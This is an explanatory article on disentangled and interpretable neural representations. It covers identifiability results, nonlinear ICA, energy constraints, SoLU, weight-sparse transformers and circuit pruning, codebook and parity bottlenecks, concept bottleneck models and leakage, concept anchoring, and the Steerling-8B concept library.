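The result is older than research on disentanglement. Hyvärinen and colleagues recount that Darmois gave a similar construction in 1952, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised slightly in 1999. The first component can be any quantity computed from the data, such as size plus position. The second is each data point's rank on some other quantity among all the points with the same first component. These ranks are spread evenly whatever the first component is, so the two components are independent. *Nonlinear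 ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since any of the observed variables could then count as one of the hidden factors. Locatello and colleagues add that every new coordinate can depend on every true factor.

Under the theorem, a method can still succeed, but only if it favors some codes over others that fit the data equally well, and if that preference happens to suit the data. In the β-VAE, one such preference comes from the separate noise added to each latent.

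### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether the inductive biases of existing methods separate the factors in practice. They trained 12,600 models, using β-VAE and five related methods on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts for each strength. Three of the data sets were versions of the shapes above with random colours, noise, or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. All the models had the same architecture and ten latents.

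No method was consistently best at disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the researchers attribute the rest to the random start. With a luckier start, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Neither reconstruction error nor the other scores they could compute without labels consistently tracked disentanglement. They also tried reusing the setting that had scored best in one test. With a new random start on the same data set and measure, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too.

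Stronger penalties generally made the noisy latent values less correlated with one another, as intended. This was of limited use because researchers usually take the means μⱼ as the representation, and with all but one of the methods the means generally became more correlated.

How to score disentanglement is itself disputed. One common measure, the mutual information gap, starts from how much information each latent carries about each factor. For every factor it takes

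(I₁ − I₂) / H,

where I₁ and I₂ are the amounts of information in the two most informative latents and H is the total information needed to specify the factor. The score is the average over factors. Under this measure, a β-VAE that represents rotation with a sine and a cosine would score poorly on rotation, because the two latents are about equally informative. Other measures check instead that each latent responds to only one factor, and would not object to the pair. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of this research, reports that the measures do not always agree and differ in systematic ways.

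### Do separate coordinates help?

Locatello and colleagues found that classifiers did not reliably learn more efficiently from the representations of models with higher disentanglement scores. People often argue that disentanglement should help, because if size has its own coordinate, a classifier for large shapes needs only that number and should therefore need fewer examples. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each model's representation. They measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 training examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000.

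On the shape data sets, most disentanglement scores did correlate with accuracy. Disentanglement may not have been the cause, since some scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains. The researchers also caution that few of their models were reliably disentangled, so better ones might give a different answer. Their negative result is therefore stronger evidence against these methods than against disentanglement itself.

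Separate coordinates might also let a model handle combinations of factors it has never seen. Someone who understands colour and size separately can imagine a large green apple after seeing only small green ones and large red ones. In one encouraging example from Higgins and colleagues, a β-VAE drew an armchair on a round office-chair base, although the data contained no such chair. One picture is weak evidence, because the model could have blended two familiar chairs without having separate coordinates for their parts. A proper test would withhold whole combinations from training and compare models with high and low disentanglement scores on those combinations. Whittington and colleagues, whose method is described below, acknowledge that Schott and colleagues have challenged the idea that disentangled representations generalise better.

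### Observing something besides the image

The images alone cannot determine the axes, so one remedy is to record something else with them. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) add an observed variable u, such as the time, a class label or the recording conditions. They assume that the factors are independent for each value of u, but that their distributions change with u.

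A linear example shows why this helps. Suppose that under condition A, size and position are independent and follow bell curves with variance 1. Any rotation of them then also gives independent coordinates. Under condition B, size has variance 0.25 and position has variance 4, so rotating by 45 degrees gives coordinates with a correlation of −0.88. Only the original axes give independent coordinates under both conditions. If both variances had instead risen to 4, the rotated coordinates would have remained independent and condition B would not have helped.

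Nonlinear mixtures need more conditions. With n latents whose distributions each have k parameters that change with u, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u that change the parameters in sufficiently different ways. Five latents whose means and variances both change would need 11 values. In most such cases, the model then determines each factor up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of its values. One exception is when the factors are normally distributed and only their means change. Shifting a round cloud of points leaves it round, so the learned axes may still be rotated relative to the true factors.

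Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on artificial data made by a random network that mixed five sources, whose distributions changed across 40 time segments. The recovered latents had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a third method failed to recover them. Because the data were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the experiment shows that training can find the solution when it exists, but it doesn't test whether natural images meet those assumptions. The researchers withdrew the published paper's proof for discrete data after finding an error in it.

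The order of observations in time can help separate the factors even if their distributions never change. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that if two factors evolve independently, the current value of one should give no information about the other at any earlier or later moment. In a video of a moving shape, for example, its current size should not help predict its position a second later. Each time lag therefore provides another test that can rule out a wrong set of coordinates. The factors must also have enough structure over time, because a video with its frames shuffled gives no more information than an unordered set of images.

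Training can also use pairs of images. Images A and B in the table above differ only in position. Given that exactly one factor changed between them, training can rule out the rotated code, in which both coordinates changed, without a label for that factor. Locatello and colleagues name such grouping of examples as a promising direction, along with data from video and from systems that interact with their environment. Training on such pairs is often called weak supervision, since someone still has to arrange them. The pairs cannot separate the width and height of a shape if the two always change together.

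With all of these methods, people name the factors only after training, but they need to know something about how the data arose. Researchers can also assume something about how the factors combine, as in the uniqueness results for sparse dictionaries, but such assumptions can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the mixing preserves the size of small changes in the factors and the angles between them, it must be linear, which excludes the nonlinear mixing these methods are meant to handle.

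### Units that cannot go below zero

The next approach constrains the units themselves. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) start from the facts that neurons in the brain cannot have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy. The close equivalents in artificial networks are ReLU and penalties on activations and weights.

Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are uniform between −1 and 1, and two units represent them. If each unit represents one factor, it needs an offset of 1 to keep its activity from falling below zero. Its energy, or average squared activity, is then 1/3 + 1² = 1.33, where 1/3 is the variance of the factor, and the two units together use 2.67. If the units instead represent the rotated mixtures 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, each mixture can fall to −1.4. Each unit then needs an offset of 1.4 and uses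 1/3 + 1.4² = 2.29, for a total of 4.59. The mixtures carry the same information but use 72% more energy.

The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because the argument adds a preference that depends on the axes. Whittington and colleagues prove that separate units use the least energy when the units are linear in the factors. They corrected one of their two theorems after publication because it omitted assumptions the result needs, including this linearity.

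In Whittington and colleagues' experiments with small networks, removing any one of the constraints led to entangled units. Encouraging sparse activity did not disentangle the factors, so ReLU seems to help by preventing negative values rather than by making activity sparse. When the network first had to undo a nonlinear distortion of its input, only its later layers had disentangled units. The researchers also added their constraints to a VAE and trained it on images of three-dimensional shapes with six factors. This VAE generally had a larger mutual information gap than any of their β-VAEs, and adding ReLU to the β-VAEs improved them too.

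These proofs assume that the factors are independent, which is rarely true outside artificial data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that a weaker condition is enough. This condition mainly concerns whether extreme values of the factors occur together.

Suppose size and horizontal position both range from −1 to 1, and one unit holds their sum. If the smallest shapes sometimes appear at the far left, the sum can reach −2, so the unit needs an offset of 2, which gives a square of 4. Two separate units would each need an offset of 1, and the squares would add up to only 2, so separate units give a smaller total. But if small shapes never appear near the left edge and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1.2. The square is then 1.44, which is less than the total of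 2 for separate units.

Dorrell and colleagues derive an exact rule for when a linear autoencoder does best with separate units for each factor. We can plot each image as a point and stretch a rubber band around all the points. When the two factors in this example are uncorrelated, separate units are best if the band encloses the circle of radius 1, as it does for the full square and for a square with slightly trimmed corners. Because the rule depends on the outermost points, a single point can decide the outcome. In one data set the researchers built, removing one point switched the best code from separate to mixed units. If all the corners are present, separate units are best even when the factors are correlated.

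The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, each image had a single bright pixel, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the two answers varied independently, the hidden units specialised in one or the other. Removing corner combinations from the data made many units mix the two. Removing diagonal combinations, or correlating the answers while keeping the corners, caused less mixing for the same amount of statistical dependence.

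People can therefore influence the axes indirectly by making sure the training data include extreme combinations of factors. For many natural factors, such combinations don't exist. No adult is two metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, so a network of this kind would probably have units that mix height and weight.

The theory also assumes at least as many units as factors, so it does not cover superposition.

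## Can an architecture push language models towards one feature per unit?

Language models very likely have more features than neurons, but researchers have designed some models whose neurons should be easier to interpret. These designs constrain how the model represents features, for example by weakening features that are spread over many neurons. Training still determines which features the model learns.

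### Making neurons compete

A transformer alternates attention with layers of neurons, called MLP layers. Their usual activation function, GeLU, is a smooth relative of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function they call SoLU:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The factors that multiply the xᵢ add up to 1, so one factor can grow only if others shrink. For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which is 95% as long. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), but SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long. SoLU therefore leaves a feature with its own neuron almost unchanged but shrinks a feature spread over many neurons.

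In early experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Following SoLU with LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, removed this performance loss. With both changes, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 95–105% of their size.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two reading passages that strongly activated each neuron, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. One neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people, and another to the word "die" only in German text. In the 64-layer model,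 the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

LayerNorm may also bring back the features that SoLU suppresses. If a whole vector is small because its features are spread out, LayerNorm enlarges it again. LayerNorm also cancels the sum in SoLU's denominator, so the rest of the network would receive the same values if the function were xᵢ·exp(xᵢ). To look for hidden features, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew the hypothesis, but the result is what one would expect if other features were passing through in small activations.

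The raters saw only strong activations, which also undermines the main result. A neuron can represent one feature when it is very active and several others when it is less active. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure for this reason.

### Removing most of the connections

Another approach is to limit the number of connections, or non-zero weights. Suppose ten neurons need to read a concept from the residual stream that a transformer's layers share. This takes ten weights if the concept has one coordinate, or channel, but can take eighty if it is spread over eight channels. A tight limit on non-zero weights therefore favors keeping each concept in one channel.

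In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this by training small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be non-zero in most places in the network. They left one part dense, a table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights did not have to store these frequencies.

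They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it. They gave every neuron and channel a switch. Switching off a neuron or channel fixes its activation at its average over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the input. An optimiser adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number left on. Because a switch has no useful gradient, the optimiser used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The researchers compared circuits at a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability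 of about 86%.

On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Switching off only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both.

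### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons, channels and points where a layer reads or writes) and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer detects the opening quotation mark and writes to two channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

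A person writing this network by hand might have used one channel for double marks and another for single marks. The model's two channels are instead roughly the sum and difference of those. Apart from scale, this is the 45-degree rotation from the "animal" and "large" example. The model's version suits attention, which has to locate the mark separately from identifying its kind. Sparsity therefore gave the channels clear meanings, though not the most obvious ones.

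The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes had exactly one meaning across the whole training set.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80, so if this explanation is right, the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list also caused the sparse model to close the list with two brackets.

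These predictions are the best evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because they concern how the complete model behaves on new inputs. But the researchers examined only three circuits closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The circuit for remembering a variable's type was only partly interpretable.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

Sparse models would be more useful if researchers could also use them to explain ordinary dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a pair of bridges connecting the two at each layer. One bridge converts the dense model's representation into the sparse model's, and the other converts it back. Each pair resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the latents are the channels of a working model.

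Training penalises inaccurate conversions by the bridges. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest.

The researchers could then change one channel in the sparse model and convert the change into an edit to the dense model. Switching the quotation mark type channel from "double" to "single" made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Editing a second feature, which tracks whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These preliminary results come from two edits to a four-layer model. They show that some of the sparse model's channels correspond to directions the dense model uses, but not that the two models compute in the same way.

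### Small circuits can mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the experiment with small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the result was less clear on a third. But the search could also find circuits for things the model did not do.

In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that completed "when Leo went to the woods" with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". No model would learn this rule from stories, but a circuit of about 30 nodes produced these completions more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible completions, "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

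In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The search used only sentences about a man and a woman. Many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite of the second person's sex, which works on those sentences but always fails when both people have the same sex. The full model was right 81% of the time in such cases, so it could not have been using that rule.

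Switching off hundreds of nodes changes what the remaining ones do. Drori found nodes that represented one thing in the full model and another in the pruned one. Drori's search fixed switched-off nodes at zero instead of at their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful to the full model. Drori regards this as a flaw in the pruning method, not as evidence against sparse training. But it means the 16-fold difference measures how small a circuit can be made while still doing a task, which is not quite the same as how much of the network normally does it.

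### Testing one weight at a time

Researchers can test a weight without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one non-zero weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then tried to describe those places with short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

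The researchers tested each description by restoring the weight only where the description applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage to the model's predictions. Restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. They also rejected descriptions that applied to more than half of the text, and kept the best of 100 candidates for each weight. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

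| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and training data. One reason for the gap between sparse and dense models is that a single weight in a dense model seldom has much effect on its own, which makes its role hard to measure. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

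Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these may have a clear role that the Python functions could not express, since the functions looked only at nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, but 0.83, above the 0.75 needed to pass, when they could also use the previous eight. Even when a weight passes, the test shows when it matters but not what it computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out.

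### Putting a dictionary inside the model

A sparse autoencoder describes a model that has already been trained, and that model may not use the directions the autoencoder finds. Codebook features, which Tamkin and colleagues proposed in 2023, make the sparse code part of the model instead. At each layer, the model must replace its representation with a combination of a few vectors from a learned codebook, and later computation uses that combination. Training minimises both the usual prediction error and the error introduced by the replacement. Unlike a concept bottleneck, this method needs no list of concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, note that the vectors often had recognisable meanings, but that the evidence comes from fairly small models and few tasks.

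Codebooks add many parameters to a model because every layer needs its own. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), adding a learned dictionary of about 33,000 directions to each layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model would have raised the total to 4.5 billion. The paper's ParityTransformer instead calculates the directions from a fixed formula, so it does not need to learn or store them.

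The formula first writes a feature's number in binary. Each coordinate of the feature's direction has its own fixed selection of those binary digits. The coordinate is positive if the selected digits include an even number of 1s, and negative otherwise. Here are four directions in four dimensions.

| Feature | In binary | No digits | First digit | Second digit | Both digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
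| 0 | 00 | + | + | + | + |
| 1 | 01 | + | + | − | − |
| 2 | 10 | + | − | + | − |
| 3 | 11 | + | − | − | + |

Any two rows agree in two places and differ in two, so the directions are at right angles. Longer binary numbers give more directions than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Mack and colleagues use a formula that can produce about four million directions in 2,048 dimensions, with no two having a cosine above 0.045 in absolute value. They also include the ordinary axes among their directions.

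At most 48 features can be active for each token. To avoid checking every direction, the model first picks the 16 axes with the largest values, then 32 more features from a fixed list attached to those 16. If the overlaps behave like random ones, the interference is typically about √(48/2,048), or 0.15. The MLP layer receives only this sparse code, but attention reads the unrestricted residual stream.

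People have fixed the coordinates in advance and let training decide what each one represents. This works because nearly perpendicular directions have no meaning until the rest of the network gives them one. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually represented unrelated concepts, so the researchers counted them separately.

Compared with sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, the ParityTransformer had features that were better for detecting concepts but harder for language models to describe. They also showed almost no absorption, in which a latent for "starts with a" stays off for "apple". Fewer edits to these features were needed to change the model's answer on three tasks, such as making it predict "he" instead of "she". That comparison favours the ParityTransformer, because one edit could replace an active feature with another,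 whereas an autoencoder needs two, one to turn a latent off and one to turn another on.

The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens of text to match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and took 1.22 times as long per token. Training therefore took about eight times as long overall, and about 14 times as long for a 203-million-parameter model.

### Why ordinary training does not find these codes

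The usual training objective rewards only accurate predictions, so training would give each feature its own neuron only if that improved predictions. These experiments suggest that it usually makes them worse in a model of fixed size. SoLU is the simplest example. Performance fell when the function weakened features spread across neurons, and recovered when LayerNorm could strengthen them again. Elhage and colleagues treat this as circumstantial evidence that models benefit from superposition, but LayerNorm may also have helped by making training easier, which is why they originally added it.

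Sparse weights add much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100–1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion when it handles numbers individually, as scattered non-zero weights require. The training method is also inefficient and leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The estimate therefore greatly overstates any disadvantage of the code itself.

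Sparse codes look quite efficient if zeros use no resources. Among models with the same number of non-zero weights, the wider ones made better predictions, partly because the choice of which weights to keep also stores information. But an ordinary model has a fixed width and uses as much computation for a zero as for any other weight, which favours sharing neurons between features.

The ParityTransformer takes more resources to train mostly because it needs more text, and hardware accounts for little of the difference. This suggests that its restrictions slow its learning, but the experiments do not show whether the main cause is the limit of 48 active features, the fixed directions or the way the model selects them.

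Sparsity also did not fully remove superposition. In Gao and colleagues' more complex circuits, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little sharing may always be useful, or that their models, with thousands of channels, were still too narrow. By comparison, sparse autoencoders often have millions of latents. Barez and colleagues report that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights was still difficult in late 2026.

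Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models gave as sparse a description of the models' computation as sparse autoencoders did. A sparse description can still use polysemantic neurons, so this does not show that each neuron represents a single feature. The result suggests that researchers can trace some computations through an existing model's neurons without training a new model.

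## What happens when concepts are named before training?

With SoLU, sparse weights and the ParityTransformer, training determines which features the model learns, and people try to name them afterwards. Other researchers choose a list of concepts before training, label examples with them, and train a network to represent each concept in a chosen place, often a specific coordinate. This does not guarantee that the coordinate named "red" represents only red, or that the network relies on it.

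### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, describe it as two functions joined end to end. The first turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each named concept. The second predicts the answer, such as the species, from those numbers alone, usually with a weighted sum. Training needs two kinds of label for every photograph: the species and the true value of each concept. One version trains both functions together and minimises

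error on the species + α × (error on the concepts),

where α sets how much the concepts matter.

A person who notices that a concept's value is wrong can correct it and get a new prediction without retraining the model. Crows and ravens are both black birds with black beaks, but ravens are larger. Suppose the model's score for "raven" minus its score for "crow" is 4 × (large) − 2. Given a photo of a distant raven, the model assigns "large" a value of 0.1. The difference is then −1.6, which gives "raven" a probability of 17%. If a birdwatcher changes "large" to 1 and leaves the values for feathers and beak alone, the difference becomes 2 and the probability rises to 88%.

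The weakness of this design is that the second function receives only the listed concepts. A standard set of bird photographs has 112 concepts for 200 species, which is enough. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a harder task from photographs of celebrities, with six concepts and 256 classes. Six yes-or-no answers have only 64 combinations, so a bottleneck that passed on only those answers could distinguish at most 64 classes.

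### Leakage

Most bottlenecks do pass on something else, because a probability between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the species also depends on webbed feet, which are not on the list. The first function could learn to give "large" a value of 0.9 for large birds with webbed feet and 0.8 for large birds without them. Both values count as "large", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second function can use the difference to tell which birds have webbed feet. Researchers call this leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues studied it in 2021. Training both functions together encourages leakage, because passing on useful information reduces the error on the species, whichever concept carries it.

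Leakage undermines both uses of the bottleneck, reading concept values and correcting them. Someone who reads a value of 0.8 for "large" does not see the information about the feet that the value also encodes. Setting the value to exactly 1 erases that information, so even an accurate correction can make the prediction worse.

One remedy is to train the second function only on the true concept values. This prevents it from learning the hidden code, but it also can't use information missing from the concept list. Hybrid models instead add unnamed units beside the named ones. This restores accuracy, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting the named concepts in a hybrid model had little effect on its predictions. The unnamed units can carry the same information, so the second function doesn't need to rely much on the named ones. In their survey of interpretable designs, Gao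 and colleagues describe CB-LLM, a language-model version that addresses this problem by using adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the unnamed part.

### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed giving each concept a vector instead of a single number. For each input, their concept embedding model computes one vector c⁺ for the case where the concept is present, another vector c⁻ for the case where it is absent, and a probability p that it is present. It passes on the mixture

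c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

If c⁺ is (2, 0), c⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.1, the mixture is (0.2, 0.9). An expert who knows the concept is present can set p to 1, and the model then passes on (2, 0). During training, the researchers set p to its true value at random a quarter of the time, so that the rest of the model learned to respond to these corrections.

These models were at least as accurate as ordinary networks of the same size, and about five percentage points more accurate on the celebrity task. Corrections also helped them more than they helped the hybrids. The models were more robust to a few wrong corrections than single-number bottlenecks were.

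Much of the extra accuracy comes from information in the vectors beyond the concepts they are named after. The vectors for "has white wings" lie close together for birds of the same species, so they contain clues to the species as well as the wings. In another test, the researchers trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird concepts. A linear classifier using the model's bottleneck then predicted the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the representation is more interpretable, but it also shows that vectors named after 28 concepts contain information about many others. Some of this is unavoidable because the features of birds are correlated, but a vector's name still describes only part of its content. The design makes corrections work well but does not solve this leakage.

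### Coordinates reserved for a thesaurus

Concept bottlenecks need a label for every concept on every example. Word vectors can be trained with much less labeling, because a thesaurus already groups words by meaning. In *Imparting interpretability to word embeddings while preserving semantic structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2021) assigned each coordinate of a GloVe vector to a concept from Roget's Thesaurus before training. They added a term to GloVe's training objective that pushes up a word's value in the coordinate of any concept it belongs to. If one coordinate stands for motion, the term pushes up the values of "walk" and "travel" in that coordinate. The term doesn't apply to words outside the chosen groups.

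Related words missing from the thesaurus groups also got large values in the corresponding coordinates. The researchers report no loss on tests of similarity, analogy and sentiment. This makes sense because GloVe's original objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so the axes can be chosen freely. Retrofitting uses a lexicon to adjust the distances between words, while this method uses one mainly to decide what the coordinates mean.

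### Anchoring one concept with a few labels

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested how few labels it takes to place a concept in a hidden layer. They used a small autoencoder that compresses a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five units and rebuilds it. The network rescales each hidden vector z to length 1, so every colour maps to a point on a sphere.

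The researchers chose the first axis, v, as the direction for red. Each training example labelled red added the penalty 1 − z·v, which is zero when z points exactly along v. A second penalty, the 100th power of the cosine between two examples, kept different colours apart. A cosine of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.37 but a cosine of 0.9 gives almost none, so this term only stops colours from bunching together. Training determined the rest of the arrangement. On average, 83 of 96,064 training examples (0.09%) were labelled red, and the researchers deliberately made the labels noisy. In some networks, they also used about 108 labels to draw vivid colours towards the plane of the first two axes, where the hues formed a colour wheel.

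Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. Suppression leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the part of z along red's direction v each time the network runs, giving z − (z·v)v. Deletion permanently sets all the weights into and out of red's unit to zero. The table gives the rise in mean squared error for several colours. The last column is for a second design, described below.

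| Colour | Suppression | Deletion | Deletion, reserved axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Green | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Blue | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Magenta | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.009 |

Suppression worked well. The measured error for pure red was close to 0.25, the error a network would have if it turned red into mid-grey, and errors for other colours rose only in proportion to their similarity to red. Deletion destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. Cyan is red's opposite on the colour wheel, and the network had evidently put it at the other end of red's axis, much as "dog" and "aeroplane" can share one unit. (The suppression formula as printed would remove cyan too, so the experiment presumably subtracted only positive values of z·v.) A later post on the work, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored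 Concepts*, explains that the anchor attracted red to the axis, but nothing stopped the network from using the axis for something else.

The second design has a fifth unit and extra penalties that push every colour off red's axis early in training. These penalties, which need no additional labels, later weaken, and the anchor draws red into the empty space. With this design, deleting the axis removed red and left cyan intact.

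However, the columns come from selected networks. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment and chose from among the most selective. They measured selectivity as the share of variation in error explained by a colour's similarity to red. For suppression, the 60 networks averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02). For deletion with a reserved axis, they averaged 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15), and some scored below 0.1. Reserving an axis therefore makes a clean deletion possible, but someone still has to test whether it worked in each network.

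The colour task is also unusual in that the network had enough dimensions to avoid making features share space. A colour has three degrees of freedom, and so does the surface of a sphere in four dimensions. In a language model, the penalties would have to keep an axis clear while a very large number of other features competed for it. The method is untested on transformers, where information about a concept might also bypass the anchored direction through other tokens or layers. Fraser and Wielopolski add that cleanly deleting a concept may leave traces that help someone find the gap and retrain the ability.

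### A concept library built by machine

The largest attempt to name concepts in advance is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found no existing list of concepts broad enough for web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. They built one with a system called Atlas, in three stages:

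1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks. A language model tagged each chunk with phrases for its topic, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity and dropped about 17,000 that a language model judged incoherent. The language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.
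3. They trained a smaller network to assign these concepts to any text, and used it to label about 11 billion chunks of training data.

A machine named Steerling's concepts before training started, and people checked the results in two studies. In the first, nine people saw only the words that were unusually common in chunks labelled with a concept, and tried to name the idea they shared. Across 100 concepts, they found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%. In the second, eight people rated how well different names fitted such lists, without knowing who had written them. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.08–2.72 for the names of nearby concepts.

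This is good evidence that the names suit the concepts, though the second study covered only 34 of them. The labels on the text are noisier. A language model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new chunks, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is barely present.

### The three parts of every score

Steerling is a diffusion language model. Instead of always predicting the next token, it fills in hidden tokens within blocks of 64, using the rest of the block and everything before it. An ordinary transformer first computes a vector h for each position. The concept module then writes h as a sum of three parts:

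h = k̂ + û + ε.

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of the vectors for named concepts, k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …, where Kᵢ is the vector for concept i and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active it is. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over concepts that have no names when training starts. The residual, ε, is whatever the other two parts don't capture.

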